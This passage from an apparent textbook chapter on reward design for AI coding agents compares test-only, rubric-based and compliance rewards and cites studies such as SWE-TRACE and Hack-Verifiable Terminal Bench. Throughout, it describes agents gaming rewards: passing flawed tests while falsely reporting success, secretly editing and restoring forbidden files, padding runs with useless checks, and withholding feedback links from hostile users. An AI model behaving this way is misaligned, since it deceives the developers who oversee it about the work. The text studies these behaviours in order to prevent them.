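A rubric is a list of requirements with weights, which a model uses to score an attempt. It can include things that program tests leave out. The tag search from the chapter on program tests shows the difference. Patch A passes the flawed test but misses notes tagged "TEA", while patch B ignores capitals, as the user asked, but fails because it lists the newest note first. Suppose patch A's closing message also claims that searches now ignore capitals:

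| Requirement | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds tags in any mix of capitals | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| Searches that worked before still work | 0.2 | No | Yes |
| Only the search code has changed | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| The final report is accurate | 0.1 | No | Yes |
| **Rubric score** | | **0.2** | **1.0** |
| **Test-only reward** | | **1** | **0** |

Training on the test would reinforce patch A, and training on the rubric would reinforce patch B.

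Developers rarely trust a rubric that far. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, combine the two scores so that a passing attempt always beats a failing one:

reward if the tests pass = γ + (1 − γ) × rubric score

reward if the tests fail = (1 − γ) × rubric score

Here γ is a number between 0.5 and 1. If it is 0.6, patch A gets 0.68 and patch B gets 0.40, so the bad patch still scores higher. The rubric can only affect the ranking of attempts that have the same test result, so faulty tests still need to be fixed. If someone corrects the test to ignore the order of the notes, both patches pass, and patch B scores 1.00 and patch A 0.68, whereas the test-only reward would score them equally.

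In SWE-TRACE, a language model writes a rubric for each issue. It covers which files and functions are relevant, what kind of edit to expect, whether the agent repeats useless checks, and how many steps are reasonable. A second model scores the finished attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, the results were:

| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on tests only | Trained on tests and rubric |
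|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 37.8% | 36.2% | 38.9% |
| 30 billion parameters | 59.2% | 61.1% | 63.5% |

Adding the rubric raised scores by 2.7 and 2.4 points over tests alone, or about 12 or 13 of the 500 issues, and the agents used about 10% fewer tokens. For the smaller model, much of the gain came from avoiding a loss, since training on tests alone left it below its starting score.

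Huang and colleagues used four general rubrics rather than one per task. The rubrics cover following a sensible workflow, gaining useful information, planning, and avoiding errors. At each step, the agent proposed several actions, and a model used the rubrics to pick the best one. The researchers kept an attempt for training only if it also passed the tests at the end. The trained agent scored 39.3% with three proposals per step and 42.6% with five, compared with 36.6% when trained using tests alone. It also ran tests in more of its attempts (87.8%, compared with 81.7%) and needed fewer steps.

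The method even helped an agent that was better at the tasks than the model judging it. The judge scored 43% on the benchmark, while the agent started at 48.0% and ended at 50.6% with the rubrics and 46.8% with tests alone. However, the judge could see the correct patch for every training task, so the gain combines the effect of the rubrics with the effect of steering the agent towards a known answer.

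Both studies measured success with the benchmark's own tests, so they show that training with rubrics can help agents pass more tests, but not that it makes them follow users' rules better or report more truthfully. A rubric can reward those behaviors only if its criteria cover them.

An agent can also learn to satisfy the rubric without doing better work. If running a test earns credit, it can run one that checks nothing. If the rubric limits the number of steps, it can skip a check that would have found a bug. If the rubric names the expected files, a good patch that fixes the problem elsewhere will lose points. Developers can look for these faults by having people rank pairs of attempts and checking how often the rubric scores match their rankings. Some pairs should include an agent that followed the rubric's steps without doing useful work.

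### Hiding the tests that set the reward

An agent can't build a lookup table for inputs it has never seen. If the search program in SpecBench had chosen between the two C compilers by their scores on hidden tests, it would have kept the genuine one, which passed 43% of them, while the other passed none. Hidden tests would have improved selection in this case, but SpecBench didn't measure what training on them would add.

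Hiding the test code isn't always enough. The agents that rebuilt the data table never saw this code, but they knew that the tests would run on their own demonstration page. A better test would connect the delivered library to a page that the testers had written, so that an empty library would fail. Ma and colleagues did this for the agents without test access.

Hidden tests also lose their value if the agent can find the answers elsewhere, as happened on SWE-Bench Pro before its maintainers blocked internet access. When a set of tests supplies the reward, training can teach the agent to exploit whatever those tests overlook, even if the agent never sees the tests. The developer needs a separate set, not used in training, to measure the result.

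Another approach is to plant shortcuts that software can detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this in command-line tasks, so no human or model has to judge whether the agent cheated. Efroni used the shortcuts to measure cheating, but a developer could also penalise an agent for taking them during training. The risk is that the agent learns to avoid only the planted kind.

### Rewarding obedience and honest reports

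The simplest way to enforce a rule is to set the reward to 0 whenever the agent breaks it. This changes the rewards for the four attempts at the start of this section to 1, 0, 0 and 0. The advantage of the attempt that edited the forbidden file falls from +1 to about −0.6, so training now discourages it.

An honest failure still gets the same reward as a false claim of success. Giving 0.2 for accurately reporting failure changes their advantages to about −0.2 and −0.7, respectively. This amount has to stay well below the reward for success, because the agent could get it by giving up immediately and saying so.

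The evidence for rewarding agents for following rules is weaker than the evidence for rubrics, because the closest results come from changing the prompt and don't show what an agent would retain after training. In OctoBench, agents complied fully more often on a second attempt after seeing a list of the rules they had broken. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the specific exploit in each setting. Gaming fell almost to zero in a setting about recording sales, but much less on the programming problems with an incorrect test.

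Agents can also exploit rewards for following rules. An agent that does nothing breaks no prohibitions, so it should be rewarded for compliance only if it also makes progress on the task. If the scorer compares files only at the end, the agent can change a forbidden file and restore it undetected. If a model judges whether the agent followed the rules, the agent may learn to exploit that model's mistakes. Where possible, it is safer to check compliance with a program, such as one that confirms a file stayed unchanged throughout the run.

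### Learning from developers' edits and objections

Developers produce feedback whenever they work with an agent. Code they keep could count as a good result, and code they delete or rewrite as a bad one. An objection such as "I told you not to change the database" is more informative because it identifies the broken rule. The agent's trainers could turn these signals into pairs of preferred and rejected attempts, or train a model to predict objections and use its predictions as a reward.

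SWE-chat and the complaints that Tang and colleagues collected could supply raw material for training, but neither study measured how much an agent would improve from it.

Edits are also an ambiguous signal, because users may delete sound code when they abandon an experiment and keep code they haven't read. If an agent's reward depends on avoiding objections, it may get as much reward for a confident report that discourages checking as for careful work.

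Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built a test for similar manipulation. A model acts as a customer service agent and has to give every customer a link for rating the conversation. The model games the specification if it withholds the link more often from hostile customers than from friendly ones. A coding agent could likewise raise its ratings by choosing when to ask for feedback. To prevent this, the developer should randomly choose which sessions to review and have someone inspect the code and commands even when the user didn't complain.
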